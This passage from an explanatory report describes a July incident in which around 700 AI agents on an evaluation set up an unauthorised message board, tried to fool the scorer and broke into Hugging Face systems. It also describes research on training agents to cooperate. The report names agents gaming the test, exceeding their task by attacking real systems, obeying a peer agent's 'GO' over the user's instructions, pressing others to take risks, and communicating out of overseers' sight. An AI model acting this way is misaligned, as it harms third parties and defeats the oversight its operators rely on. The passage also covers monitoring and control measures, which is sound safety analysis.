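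Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of the tasks left a request for help in a shared software service, where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of those involved ran an internal research model, and most of the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

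The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it. Hugging Face later concluded that the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions (technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). But Wijk and colleagues read the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked.

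The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked which method they used. Some had read about this check in the benchmark's research paper and public code, and they warned the others on the board, but OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include it. Some agents continued the attack for days after finding the correct flag, although this couldn't raise their scores. The false belief spread much like the orchestrator's mistake about time zones in the invoice example, except that these agents chose to read each other's messages.

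Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed, but together they got the attackers in, Fortune (2026) reports. As in the Navier–Stokes search, failed attempts did little to set the agents back, but here no checker rejected a success that broke the rules.

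### How the agents influenced one another

The agents set up their own hierarchy without being told to. One agent, which had the same task as the board's founder, sent hundreds of assignments to others, and many recipients passed part of the work on. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had received assignments that could be traced back to this coordinator. Agents also developed signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other, but some still duplicated work or ignored requests to pause.

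Some agents also put the group's aims ahead of their own tasks. They ran experiments that were likely to make them fail the test but would give the others information about the scorer. A few looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take the same risk.

Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack quickly joined in the attack. They might have made similar choices without persuading each other, since most ran the same model, many had impossible tasks, and agents usually found the board while already looking for a way to cheat.

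Individual records are better evidence of influence. One agent noted that the user had asked it to attack the target program, not Hugging Face, and paused. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although the second had no authority to give it. Reid and colleagues warn of the same risk.

Other agents refused. Some left the board after recognising that the group was attacking real systems. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would mean manipulating a real person. Some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But hundreds of agents were still willing to continue.

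Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and far more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. It made mistakes, some of which they didn't notice for a while, and it might have given a misleading account because it was one of the models involved in the attack. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the explanations of the agents' behavior.

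OpenAI also missed early signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. In early July, the security team rebuilt the shared service after an outage, which erased the board, but the agents soon created another. OpenAI's automated monitors, which read models' reasoning, weren't running on the test. The company says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. In a later evaluation, ChatGPT's harness and system prompt reduced the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

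### Training agents to cooperate

In interviews in September, Brown said OpenAI's models now sometimes train in environments with other agents. The agents have tools for messaging each other and are encouraged to reach goals together. Earlier reasoning models had trained alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. Brown said teaching models to cooperate was very difficult.

This training may also help explain the message board. OpenAI believes models that had learned to cooperate with the proper tools carried the habit over to tasks where those tools were switched off. Unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model and also rewarded increasingly complex forms of cheating. The timing supports OpenAI's explanation, but the company hasn't published a comparison with a model trained alone.

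According to 许 in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, Brown blames the incident on models with the wrong values rather than on the use of many agents. In his view, agents can cooperate on the right task or in pursuit of the wrong reward. That is a fair account of why the agents were inclined to cheat. But OpenAI's report also says that the board let agents combine their work and achieve far more than any of them could alone, so cooperation still affected how much harm they could do.

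A study from November 2026 shows in more detail how such training can work. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams of four copies of a small Qwen model with no leader or assigned roles. Each agent decided when to send messages and when to read them. The whole team received one reward,

R = S(1 − 0.25c),

where S is 1 if at least one agent gave the correct final answer and 0 if none did, and c is the share of the team's token allowance that it used. A team that succeeded with half its tokens therefore scored 0.875. Training compared eight teams on the same problem and reinforced the behaviour of those that scored above average.

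In one task, each agent received a private number and the team had to put all the numbers in order. Suppose each message has a 95% chance of being sent, read and recorded correctly. The agent collecting the numbers would have all of them 86% of the time in a team of four (0.95³), but only 46% of the time in a team of sixteen (0.95¹⁵). Larger teams therefore need more reliable communication. Agents also have to wait for everyone before answering, which agents in the Silo-Bench experiments often failed to do.

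The researchers tested the trained agents in teams of up to sixteen. With eight agents, the teams solved over 25 times as many sorting problems as the best alternative. The alternative must have solved fewer than 4% of them, so the ratio reflects how hard the task was without this training more than how good the trained teams were.

In the other task, agents searched a maze for an exit. Communication cut repeated exploration by nearly half, and the teams succeeded up to 9.4 percentage points more often than the same number of agents trained to search alone. Comparing groups of the same size is more informative because a larger group can do better simply by making more attempts.

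Rewarding each agent separately undermined cooperation. An agent used its own tokens to send a message that might help only a teammate, so it had a reason to stay silent. The shared reward removed this conflict.

### Learned and designed organisation

Jha and colleagues expect learned organisation to replace hierarchies designed by people, as learned methods have replaced hand-written rules elsewhere in AI. Their own teams were still partly designed, since the prompt described the shared goal and suggested useful kinds of message. The tasks were also much simpler than developing software. The July agents are a more striking example, because they developed a division of roles similar to Cursor's planners and workers without anyone designing it.

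The Navier–Stokes effort is weaker evidence for self-organisation than it might seem, because people chose the variants, moved agents between problems, asked for different approaches and decided when the groups should share findings. Keeping the groups separate also had an advantage, because agents couldn't copy a mistake from a group whose messages they didn't see.

Agents running on OpenAI's models don't always organise themselves well. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a test in which 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents had three hours to build a civilisation in Minecraft. Zombies killed many of them on the first night, and the group abandoned many of its plans. Four agents then spent 11 minutes choosing who would apply one piece of fertiliser to one block of wheat. This was only one run, in a setting unlike the model's usual work.

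Agents may also agree too easily. In the debate experiments, agents with correct answers often gave them up when no other agent agreed. In July, the agents moved from an assigned task to fooling the scorer and then to attacking another company, and most of the agents that found the board went along with it.

Training on a shared reward could make such drift worse. If a team cheats and gets the right answer, the s³ method reinforces everything its agents wrote, including messages from agents that helped it cheat. Agents have little opportunity to cheat when sorting numbers, but they have much more in a research or software project. Developers can also design the reward to discourage conformity. Jha and colleagues reward the team's best answer because rewarding the average would encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then argue until they agreed.

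OpenAI is now training models to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them, and to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken. It is also strengthening the isolation between agents, but software limits can also fail, as they did in July when the agents got past them through previously unknown flaws. The company now requires monitors that read its more capable models' reasoning during training and testing whenever those models can use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Brown regards such monitoring as a way to gain time, because models are getting better at controlling what their visible reasoning reveals.
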